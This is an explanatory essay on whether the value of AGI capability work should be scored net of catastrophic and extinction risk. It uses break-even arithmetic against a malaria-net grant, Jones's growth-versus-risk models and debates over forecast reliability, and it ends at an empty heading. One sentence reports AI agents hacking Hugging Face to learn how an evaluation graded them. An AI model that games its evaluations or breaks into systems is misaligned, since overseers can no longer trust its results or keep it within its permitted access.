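# Whether to count catastrophic risk when scoring the value of AGI development

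## What is being scored, and what could be counted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies, governments and donors bring it closer by paying for capability work. This is the research, engineering and investment that make AI systems more capable, as distinct from work that makes them safer. Capability work competes for money with health programmes, safety research and other science, so comparing them requires a common score. Few people dispute that the score should include gains in income and medicine. The disagreement is over whether to include the chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong and kills people who had no part in building or buying it, possibly everyone.

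Some funders face the comparison directly. In August Coefficient Giving (2026), an American philanthropic organisation, announced a $276 million grant, shared with GiveWell, for malaria bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell, which looks for the programmes that do the most good per dollar, expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, mostly of children under five, or about one death per $4,100. Coefficient Giving also funds work on economic growth and on catastrophic risks from AI. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen present all three as ways for the organisation to help others as much as its resources allow.

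Suppose the same $276 million, spent on capability work, would save 1 million lives through faster drug discovery. Counting only those lives, the work would score about fifteen times as high as the nets. If it also added a 1 in 8,000 chance that everyone dies, counting that risk would bring its score below that of doing nothing.

### Direct benefits

Direct benefits are the gains in income, science, medicine and services that AI brings when it works as intended. Estimating benefits of this kind takes a lot of work, as the malaria grant shows. In GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the researchers start from about 92 million nets, of which they think 46 million would not otherwise reach anyone. They put malaria mortality among under-fives without nets at 0.88%, and estimate that a net cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending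 on the place, for each year of effective protection. They also allow for wear, as the share of infants sleeping under a net falls from more than 80% just after a campaign to around 50% after two years and perhaps 20% after three.

Scoring capability work requires the same steps. The scorer has to estimate what the project yields, how much of that would have arrived anyway, how many people it reaches, and how long the world stays ahead of where it would have been without the project.

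Much of the gain goes to outsiders. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from the price. Berger and Oehlsen point out that markets supply too few new ideas, such as treating infections with penicillin, because nobody can capture their full value. They cite an estimate that a dollar of research and development returns about $14 to society as a whole. Harms can also be external. Makers of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that thinned the ozone layer, did not pay for the skin cancers their product threatened to cause, and no single firm had a reason to stop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, states that AI developers likewise bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create.

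A funder can therefore learn little about a project's benefits or harms to society from the developer's profit. The usual remedy is to score the project by its social return, the total gain to society from each dollar spent, regardless of who receives it. This is standard practice for benefits, but people disagree about whether to count harms outside the transaction as well.

### Harms that reach whole populations

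AI already causes familiar kinds of harm. Chatbots invent facts, coding assistants write faulty software, and people act on misleading advice. Most of this harm falls on those who chose to use the product, or on their customers, who can complain, sue or stop paying. Such failures make the product less useful, so a careful estimate of direct benefits already subtracts them.

Population-level risk is the chance of harm to whole populations, whether or not they use AI, up to the death of everyone. An engineered pandemic is the clearest case, because the virus could infect people who never used the AI that helped someone design it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research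 Priorities* (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. Attacks on infrastructure are another case, because a hacker who uses AI to find flaws in the software behind a power grid or a hospital system could harm everyone who depends on it.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Human extinction is better thought of as the most severe outcome of other risks than as a separate risk, since a bad enough pandemic or a permanent loss of control could lead to it. Existential risk is slightly broader, covering extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

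California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a low threshold for catastrophe, at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's AI Act gives no such figure, but *Recital 110* in its preamble lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU rules require developers of the models they cover to always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The death of everyone would mean about 160 million times as many deaths as the death of 50 people. A score that treated both simply as "catastrophe" would be useless, so it has to account for size separately from probability.

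Job losses and over-reliance on AI also affect people who never use it. But these harms mostly reduce income and weaken judgement rather than cause deaths, and subtracting them from the direct benefits makes the arithmetic simpler.

### The net-value formula

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and EU legislators wrote nearly the same words into *Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. Subtract that from the direct benefits and the result is a score:

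> Net value = direct benefits − (added probability of catastrophe × people affected × value per life)

If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, the project that saves 1 million lives breaks even when the added probability times 8.2 billion equals 1 million. That probability is about 0.012 percentage points, or one chance in 8,200. Any larger increase makes the project a net harm. Because the benefit and the harm are both counted in lives, the calculation doesn't require a value per life.

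To beat the malaria grant at the same price, the project must save at least 67,000 lives on net, which lowers the most it can add to the risk to about 0.0114 percentage points. Only a very narrow range of added risk would make the project worth doing but worse than bed nets. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the added probability is above or below about one in 8,000.

A project can add more risk of a smaller catastrophe before the expected deaths equal the lives it saves. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people worldwide, so a project that saves 1 million lives would break even if it raised the chance of another disaster on that scale by about 14 percentage points.

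| Deaths in the catastrophe | Break-even added probability, project saving 1 million lives | The same, project saving 67,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million (Covid-19) | 14 percentage points | 0.96 |
| 82 million (1% of people) | 1.2 | 0.082 |
| 820 million (10%) | 0.12 | 0.0082 |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 0.012 | 0.0008 |

A real project might slightly raise several of these probabilities. The scorer would then calculate the expected harm from each outcome and subtract the total.

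The "added" risk in the formula is marginal risk, the change in the total risk from AI that one project or one developer causes, given what everyone else will do. Surveys usually ask about the total. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Marginal risk can be very different from the total, but a project responsible for even one four-hundredth of a 5% total would cause enough expected deaths to offset its million lives.

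### Units, time and whose lives count

A count of lives treats every death as equal. Many health economists prefer the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health; a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. The choice of unit changes the project's break-even. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) uses a rounded average of 40 remaining years for people alive today, so the death of everyone would mean the loss of some 328 billion life-years before any adjustment for health. The break-even rises from 0.012 to 0.018 percentage points if the million people whom the project saves are small children with 60 years ahead of them, and falls to 0.003 if they are elderly patients who gain ten years each.

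Neither unit can measure a rise in incomes. To compare income with deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is what people or governments will pay to cut small risks of death, expressed per death avoided. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to escape a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million and can expect to avoid one death. American agencies use similar figures. Jones multiplies $10 million by a 1% risk of death and gets a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person, more than average annual output per head in the United States (about $85,000). A person could reasonably pay more than a year's output because the payment protects all the years they have left.

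At $10 million a life, a project that adds $10 trillion to the world's income and saves nobody has the same break-even risk as the one that saves a million people. At $1 million a life, the income project could add ten times as much risk and still break even. So the dollar value of a life matters when the benefits come as income, but cancels out when they come as lives. The $10 million figure is American, and poorer people can pay less to avoid the same danger. A funder who valued each country's deaths at local willingness to pay would also give the malaria grant a lower score.

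A discount rate sets how much less a benefit or disaster counts the later it arrives. Bostrom distinguishes two reasons for discounting. The first is that people may not live to enjoy a distant benefit, but a model that includes the chance of dying already accounts for this. The second is pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it comes later. At 3% a year, which he treats as a medium rate, a year of life 40 years from now counts for 31% of a year today. At 1%, close to the rate that Jones uses, it counts for 67%. After two centuries, the figures are about 0.3% and 13%, so a funder who discounts at 3% has implicitly decided to give distant generations almost no weight.

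On the person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, taken here to be those who exist now. The impersonal view also counts the lives of people whose existence depends on what the present generation does. Bostrom takes the first view and leaves the second for later work. Jones's model can accommodate both views because he includes a separate term for the welfare of future generations, which he sets to zero in his main calculation.

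The 8.2 billion in the worked example counts only people alive today, in line with the person-affecting view. If a funder also counts, at full weight, 100 billion people who would live later if humanity survived, the break-even for the million-life project drops below a thousandth of a percentage point. The break-even changes much less for a catastrophe that leaves enough survivors to rebuild, since most of those later people might still be born. The impersonal view can also increase the benefits counted, if AGI would protect humanity against other threats to its survival.

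### Whether, when, and one more unit

People who argue about AGI often run three questions together, and the formula takes different inputs for each.

Deciding whether to build AGI at all means comparing the whole future with it to the whole future without it. The right probability to use here is the total risk, weighed against all the benefits AGI could ever bring, including relief from other dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, come close to saying that AGI should never be built. But Bostrom reads even them as favouring superintelligence (AI far beyond the human level) after a very long delay.

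Someone can be sure that humanity should build AGI and equally sure that it should not do so this decade. Deciding when to build it means comparing dates. Waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but about 170,000 people die every day. If AGI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay has to cut the risk that AGI kills everyone by roughly three-quarters of a percentage point to save as many lives as it loses.

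The value of one more unit of capability work depends on what other developers are doing. If rival companies would reach the same result a month later, the project's score should include only one month of benefits and the risk added by arriving a month earlier. That added risk could even be negative. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes modelling in which faster technology reduces the probability of catastrophe by bringing safety sooner.

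Berger and Oehlsen show how the answers can differ. They think the median outcome of AI progress is likely to be very positive, but they direct most of their AI funding toward addressing the worst cases, partly because commercial investors already push hard to advance capabilities and neglect the dangers. A critic can just as coherently find the total risk intolerable and concede that one small laboratory adds almost nothing to it.

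### Five positions on what to count

One position scores capability work like other research, by its direct benefits alone. Another is based on how large a chance of extinction people would accept in return for much faster economic growth. Jones models this trade-off, and *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), explains it for general readers. Bostrom and others weigh the lives AI might end against those it might save or lengthen, counting only people who exist now. Writers who take the impersonal view also count the generations who would never live if humanity died out. The fifth position sets a limit on the risk itself, or on particular capabilities, that applies however large the benefits are. The AI "red lines" in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which cover unauthorised self-replication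 and help with making weapons, among other things, are close to this kind of limit.

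## The case for counting direct benefits alone

Analysts usually leave out catastrophic risk by borrowing a standard estimate of what research returns to society, which has no term for catastrophe. Few argue outright that a catastrophe should count for nothing. The usual figure is $5 of gain for each dollar spent. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, used it as the headline of a *Fact of the Week* (2021). *Quantifying fault tolerant simulation of strongly correlated systems using the Fermi-Hubbard model* (2024), a paper on quantum computing, uses the same figure to value savings. It assumes that money saved in one field goes to research in another, so that each dollar saved is worth $5 to the economy, and refers readers elsewhere for the method.

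This does little harm for most research, but anyone who applies the multiplier to capability research drops the catastrophe term without deciding to.

### How economists arrive at the multiplier

ITIF took its figure from the economists Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who models AI risk) and Lawrence Summers. In the published version of their work, Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine a country that stops all research for a year and then resumes the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, which in the United States is about 2.7% of output. But it reaches every later level of income a year late, so people are 1.8% poorer in each year from then on. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent loss of 1.8% is worth 36% of one year's output today. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives $13.30 per dollar, close to the $14 that Berger and Oehlsen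 cite. In general:

> Return per dollar = (g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y)

Here g is the growth that a year's research produces, r is the discount rate, and x ÷ y is the share of output spent on research. The return is $66.70 at a discount rate of 1% and $9.50 at 7%. Jones and Summers then vary their other assumptions one at a time from the baseline.

| Assumption | Return per dollar |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
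| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| New ideas also need new equipment, counted as a cost | $4.00 to $5.30 |
| Official statistics overstate inflation by 0.65 points a year | $18.10 |
| Longer lives count as income | $15.80 to $31.90 |

They settle on about $5 as a conservative figure and think reasonable allowances for health or mismeasured inflation could raise it to $10 or even $20.

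The method's strength is that total research spending includes the failures that case studies tend to leave out, and sales that one company takes from another cancel out in total output. But past output can only reflect harms that have already happened. If some line of research had carried a 1% chance of killing everyone and the world had been lucky, the growth figures would be the same as if there had been no risk. None of the adjustments in the table corrects for this.

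Economists look for hidden costs of research and development (R&D). *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) puts the social cost of the labour and capital behind a dollar of R&D at $1.20, and adds the value of other projects that lose scientists to that R&D. A term for catastrophic risk would add one more such cost.

### Davidson's comparison with giving cash

A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so a return in dollars can't show whether research does more good than other causes. *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson 2022), a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), adapts the Jones and Summers method to account for this.

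He begins with a toy example. The world spends $2 trillion a year on R&D, which raises productivity by 1%. An extra $20 billion is 1% more spending, so productivity grows by 1.01% that year instead, and everyone's income is 0.01% higher afterwards. For 8 billion people over 50 years, that is 400 billion person-years with incomes 0.01% higher.

Davidson then converts income into welfare by assuming that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. A 10% raise is therefore worth as much to a poor person as to a rich one, and a thousand raises of 0.01% are worth about as much as one raise of 10%. On this assumption, the $20 billion does as much good as giving 400 million people a 10% raise for one year. Handing out the same money in $50 payments to people who live on $500 a year would also give 400 million people a 10% raise, so research and cash do exactly the same amount of good in this toy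 example.

His realistic version makes research look worse. He credits R&D with only 40% of productivity growth, since things like start-ups and learning on the job also contribute. He guesses that the world as a whole gets 70% of the productivity gains made at the frontier. Higher productivity also lets firms buy more machines, which multiplies the benefit by 1.5. Together these three changes multiply the result by 0.42.

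Ideas also get harder to find. Davidson estimates that each doubling of productivity makes the next idea about five times as hard to reach, so extra research today partly produces discoveries that others would have made later. But he also counts benefits for much longer than 50 years, and the remaining changes roughly cancel out. He concludes that 180 million people would get the raise, compared with 400 million in the toy example.

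Open Philanthropy measured impact in multiples of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. On that scale, giving it to someone who earns $500 a year scores 100x, and average R&D spending scores 45x. Its global health team required roughly 1,000x for a grant. In a shorter summary, *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022), Davidson adds that the R&D estimate could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. He also thinks the best projects, or campaigns for more skilled-worker visas, might do far better than average R&D.

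Davidson calls his omission of harms, including added catastrophic risk, "a very significant limitation" and thinks it would be a mistake to act on the estimate without considering them. His example is gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens deadlier and easier to spread. He also left out the most extreme benefits. If R&D today hastened the arrival of AI that does research itself, the return could be more than 100 times higher, but he thought it fair to exclude that case since he had excluded the large harms. His 45x estimate therefore covers ordinary research in a world without such a breakthrough.

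He accounts for extinction in his model only by discounting future benefits by 0.2% a year for the chance that a disaster cuts them off. Extra R&D doesn't change that rate.

Even a small increase in extinction risk could outweigh the direct benefits of R&D. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones values a year of American life at about six years' consumption. On Davidson's logarithmic scale, that makes a year of life worth about 63 one-year raises of 10%, so $20 billion of R&D does as much good as adding 2.9 million years of life. Extinction would deprive people now alive of about 328 billion years of life, so an added extinction risk of about one in 115,000 would cancel the whole gain. Assigning a lower value to the lives of poorer people would raise that threshold somewhat.

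### Unreliable probabilities

Some people would leave catastrophic risk out because they think nobody can put a usable number on it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for distrusting the numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

No past event resembles extinction by AI, so forecasters can't estimate its probability from past cases, the way insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. They also have no theory of technological progress and governance comparable to the physics that lets researchers extrapolate from many small asteroid impacts to rare large ones. That leaves personal judgement, and people disagree widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and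 forecasters with strong records spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

Track records can't settle whose estimates of rare dangers are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell her apart from a flawless forecaster. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing.

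These are good reasons to distrust any particular figure, but a scorer who drops the term is still assuming a risk of zero, the figure most favourable to the project. Suppose the project from the earlier example, which saves 1 million lives, accounts for a thousandth of the total risk. It would cause about 31,000 expected deaths at the forecasters' median, 246,000 at the AI experts' median, and 984,000 at 12%, which almost cancels the benefit. The project could therefore be excellent or nearly worthless, depending on which estimate is used.

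Some people who build the technology remain worried. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The article mostly objects to the deference such people receive as experts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to the use of these forecasts in public policy. They argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on guesses that reasonable people reject, but they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation that chooses bed nets over computer chips restricts nobody's freedom, so their objection doesn't extend to a funder's score. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on the essay asked whether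 such policies shouldn't also be good if the risk turns out to be high.

The lack of precedent is as much a problem for the benefits. AGI has never cured a disease or doubled an economy, so anyone who rejects extinction forecasts for lack of similar cases should also reject forecasts of explosive growth. Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent about this. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, likens AI to electricity and the internet. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold over decades and counts existential threats among the "valid things to worry about".

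Their recent writing is mostly about remedies. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, favours making society more resilient over extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. News later broke that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In response, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) sought a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Resilience is worthwhile only if there is some harm to withstand, so even their approach needs a term for harm, perhaps a small one.

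### Concrete benefits and speculative harms

Cancer patients are real, and it can seem perverse to delay their treatment because of a scenario that resembles a film. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, calls AI extinction "a made-up risk" and likens it to aliens landing tomorrow. When prominent figures in the industry called for slower development in September 2026, the panel on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed how much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer treatments.

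But a drug that some future AI might discover is speculative too, unlike a malaria net, since researchers have measured how many deaths nets prevent. If weak evidence is a reason to discount the danger from AGI, it is also a reason to discount the cures.

Kaplan argues that the probability of extinction appears to be fairly low, though not zero. He may be right. But the benefits of the project that saves 1 million lives outweigh its risk only if it adds less than a 1 in 8,200 chance of extinction, so the formula should include an estimate of that chance, with reasons. Kaplan also accepts biological warfare as a real danger that people understand, and a model that might help novices make biological weapons adds to that danger.

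Other sceptics also keep a term for harm. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing defenders of technological progress, rejects talk of extinction odds. But they think governments and criminals could use AI to do terrible damage, and that AI developers and governments need to account for the real risks. They would put less weight on extinction and more on catastrophes that leave survivors.

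Lawyers have argued in the opposite direction. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty doesn't excuse inaction when the harm could be irreversible. They conclude that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands proof before acting, but it doesn't give a funder a figure to subtract from the direct benefits.

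### Leaving the harm to courts, insurers and regulators

A developer might accept that the harm is real but say that counting it is someone else's job. Carmakers don't deduct road deaths when they estimate the value of a new engine. They meet safety rules, buy insurance and pay damages when at fault, and these costs give them a reason to build safer cars. If the law makes developers pay for the harm their AI causes, that harm becomes an ordinary business expense rather than an externality.

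The libertarian writer Adam Thierer defends a version of this for AI. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, describes his case for "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. The essay also describes the related view that competition will push companies towards safety, and accepts that this view has some merit. But buyers have far less reason to switch to a competitor when a product harms other people rather than them.

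Liability works poorly for very large harms because a company can't pay more than it has. At $10 million a life, a disaster that killed 7 million people would do $70 trillion of damage. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing it, the expected harm is $700 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion. An insurer's funds are limited too. After extinction there would be no court, claimant or company, so the expected payment for that outcome is zero.

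Courts could try to collect before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident reveals a flaw that might have led to one, a judge could award punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation for the harm done. If about a hundred such accidents were expected for every $70 trillion disaster, charging $700 billion per accident would cover the whole expected harm. But a company worth $1 trillion could pay that only once, and a catastrophe might come without any smaller accidents first.

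The court would also need to know how many warnings to expect per disaster, which amounts to knowing the probability of disaster. Insurers need that probability to set a premium, and Narayanan and Kapoor chose car insurance as their example because insurers have so many past accidents to work from. Someone who thinks the probability is unknowable therefore can't also rely on courts and insurers to price the risk accurately.

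Regulators are the most promising of the three because they can act before anyone dies. They can block a release or demand safeguards without agreeing on an exact probability of catastrophe. But although the EU rules require developers of covered models to assess the risk of loss of control, no one bills those developers for whatever danger remains.

Even with a good regulator, a philanthropic funder couldn't safely rank projects by benefits alone. A carmaker deciding whether to build an engine has to consider what it will pay for insurance and damages, but a funder comparing capability work with malaria nets is asking which does more good overall. If the funder leaves the harm to a regulator, and the regulator permits the project because the risk is within legal limits, the funder's comparison omits the harm entirely.

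### Large benefits and large dangers go together

Charles Jones points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the benefits and the existential risk are correlated. AI that can do the work of every scientist might raise living standards enormously, but the same abilities would make it hard to control or dangerous in the wrong hands. AI that only speeds up paperwork is much less likely to bring such large benefits or pose such dangers.

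Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI is an ordinary technology and a 10% chance that it transforms the world. The project from before saves 100,000 lives in the ordinary case and 9.1 million in the transformative one, for an average of 1 million. Suppose also that it adds no extinction risk in the ordinary case and a 1 in 800 risk in the transformative one.

| What the scorer assumes | Lives saved | Expected deaths | Score |
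|---|---|---|---|
| AI is ordinary | 100,000 | 0 | +100,000 |
| AI is transformative | 9.1 million | 10.25 million | −1.15 million |
| Transformative benefits with ordinary danger | 9.1 million | 0 | +9.1 million |
| Both cases, weighted by probability | 1 million | 1.025 million | −25,000 |

The 9.1 million score combines the growth of one forecast with the safety of another, and nobody has described a world in which it would be correct. Someone could defend the score by explaining how AI would become that capable while its makers kept it safe, but this would be a claim about the risk and would need its own evidence. The correlation between growth and risk is also imperfect in the other direction, since a fairly unimpressive model might help someone release a virus without adding much to growth.

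A consistent scorer can leave out both the transformative benefits and the catastrophic risk, as Davidson did. But his result for ordinary research is 45x, far below the 1,000x bar, which is a problem for advocates of capability work. He also tried more optimistic scenarios that stopped short of those extremes. They raised the return by up to about seven times, which still left research at about a third of the bar. To compete, capability work needs either an unusually good project or the transformative benefits, which come with the catastrophic risk.

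### Where leaving out the risk is reasonable

A catastrophe term would make no difference to the score for a great deal of research. By the earlier arithmetic, $20 billion of average R&D would have to raise the chance of extinction by one in 11.5 million before the harm reached 1% of the benefit. Work on sturdier bed nets or cheaper batteries has no plausible way to cause extinction, so estimating that risk would be a waste of time. Software that designs drugs is a harder case, because similar methods might help someone design a toxin. Training a more capable general model is a harder case still, and a developer who calls its risk negligible should justify that claim.

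The other reasonable case is research that another body charges for its risk. That body would have to set the charge at the full expected damage to outsiders, collect it before any harm happens, and be able to stop a project that can't pay. The scorer could then subtract the charge from the direct benefits to account for the expected harm.

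## The case for setting extinction risk against economic growth

Anyone who counts both the transformative benefits and the catastrophic risk has to decide how much risk the benefits justify. Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, treats this as a single choice for all of humanity. In his model, AI makes everyone richer while it runs, but each year also carries some chance that everyone dies. A planner who cares equally about all people decides how long to run it. Jones circulated the model as a working paper in 2023, and other economists have since tested how the answer changes under different assumptions.

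### When to switch the AI off

Consumption is what an average person spends on goods and services in a year. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and the chance of extinction is δ a year. If the planner runs it for T years, the world survives with probability e^(−δT), and she chooses T to make this as large as possible:

> Expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(gT)

Here c₀ is consumption today, and u(c) is utility, the well-being a person gets from a year at consumption c. Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which the survivors live at the new level of consumption forever. Population and the discount rate would multiply the whole expression by the same amount for every T, so they don't affect the decision.

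Suppose the planner is thinking about one more year. Consumption would rise by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. Against that, she runs a risk δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). She should carry on while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal. Rearranging gives Jones's rule:

> v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ

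The left-hand side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American. He spreads a $10 million value of a statistical life over 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year, and divides that by annual consumption of about $40,000.

If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the ratio of growth to risk (g ÷ δ) is 10. The planner lets AI run until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. At a 2% annual risk the ratio is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so she never switches the AI on. With 10% growth, she switches it on only if the annual risk is below about 1.7%.

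By the same ratio, if a project permanently raised everyone's consumption by 1%, the planner would accept up to a sixth of a percentage point (about 0.17) of added extinction risk.

### How fast extra income loses its value

How long the AI should run depends on how quickly v(c) rises as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When it is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. When it is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, and when it is 3, to an eighth. If today's average American consumption counts as 1, the first two cases are:

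> Risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility): u(c) = 6 + log c
>
> Risk aversion of 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c

A year of life today has a value of 6 on both curves. With logarithmic utility, v(c) equals 6 + log c, so it reaches 10 when log c is 4 and consumption is 55 times today's level. At 10% annual growth, consumption takes 40 years to reach that level. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving those 40 years is 67%, so the planner accepts a 1 in 3 chance of extinction.

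With risk aversion of 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, so she stops after four and a half years.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI at 1% annual risk | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total extinction risk | Years of AI at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

A 55-fold rise is about the gap in living standards between the United States and the least developed countries today. American output per person has risen only about 18-fold since 1870. The logarithmic planner would accept a 1% annual risk of extinction for a 55-fold rise but would refuse to begin at 2%. Jones thinks both figures are well within the plausible range for the true risk.

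### Why even infinite wealth is worth little

In Jones's second model, AI carries a one-off extinction risk when it arrives. He calculates the largest risk at which humanity would still be better off with AI, so he doesn't have to guess δ. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which he calls a singularity. He discounts the future at an effective 1% a year, on top of the chance of dying.

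| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2, the planner would accept barely more risk for infinite consumption than for 10% growth, because the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. That value is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth makes life only a sixth better. If the alternative were to stay at today's income forever, she would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. But ordinary growth of 2% would deliver half of that improvement anyway, once she discounts the future, which lowers the limit to 1 in 14.

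Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so if people valued income that way, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that much of economics assumes risk aversion above 1.

The ceiling is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Economists estimate risk aversion from people's choices about fairly modest changes in income, and nobody has ever chosen between $40,000 a year and an unlimited income. New products might also raise the ceiling. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics, and future inventions might let people live far better than any amount of money allows today.

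### The exception for longer lives

In the last two columns of the table, AI also halves mortality, so that people live to 200 on average. A planner with risk aversion of 2 then accepts a 29% chance of extinction instead of 4.9%, because an extra year of life, unlike extra income, keeps its value as people get richer. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being in the same units, since both are chances of dying.

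Faster growth contributes very little to the 29% limit. If growth stays at 2% and mortality halves, Jones's formula still gives a limit of about 26%. At his discount rate, halving mortality lengthens a discounted life from 50 years to 67, and a planner who cared only about discounted years of life would accept a 1 in 4 risk of extinction to get that gain.

Even a smaller medical gain, such as AI raising life expectancy from 100 to 110, would raise the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 9.3%. If people had to wait 30 years for mortality to halve, the acceptable risk would fall from 29% to about 20%. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on AI's medical benefits than on its effect on income. The same calculation applies to a planner who counts only people alive today and discounts their futures at 1% a year. Bostrom's timing model, covered in the next section, starts from medical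 gains of this kind.

Jones then gives the future more weight. Without any medical gains, this makes the planner more careful, cutting the acceptable risk for a singularity from 7.1% to 3.1% with risk aversion of 2. With mortality halved, giving the future more weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%. His model holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future counts nearly all those extra people.

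The 91% figure depends heavily on the discount rate, though. Jones picked one that leaves the effective rate just above zero when AI halves mortality, which makes that future enormously valuable. In his simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, the planner still accepts a risk of up to 50%.

### A planner who tolerates almost no risk

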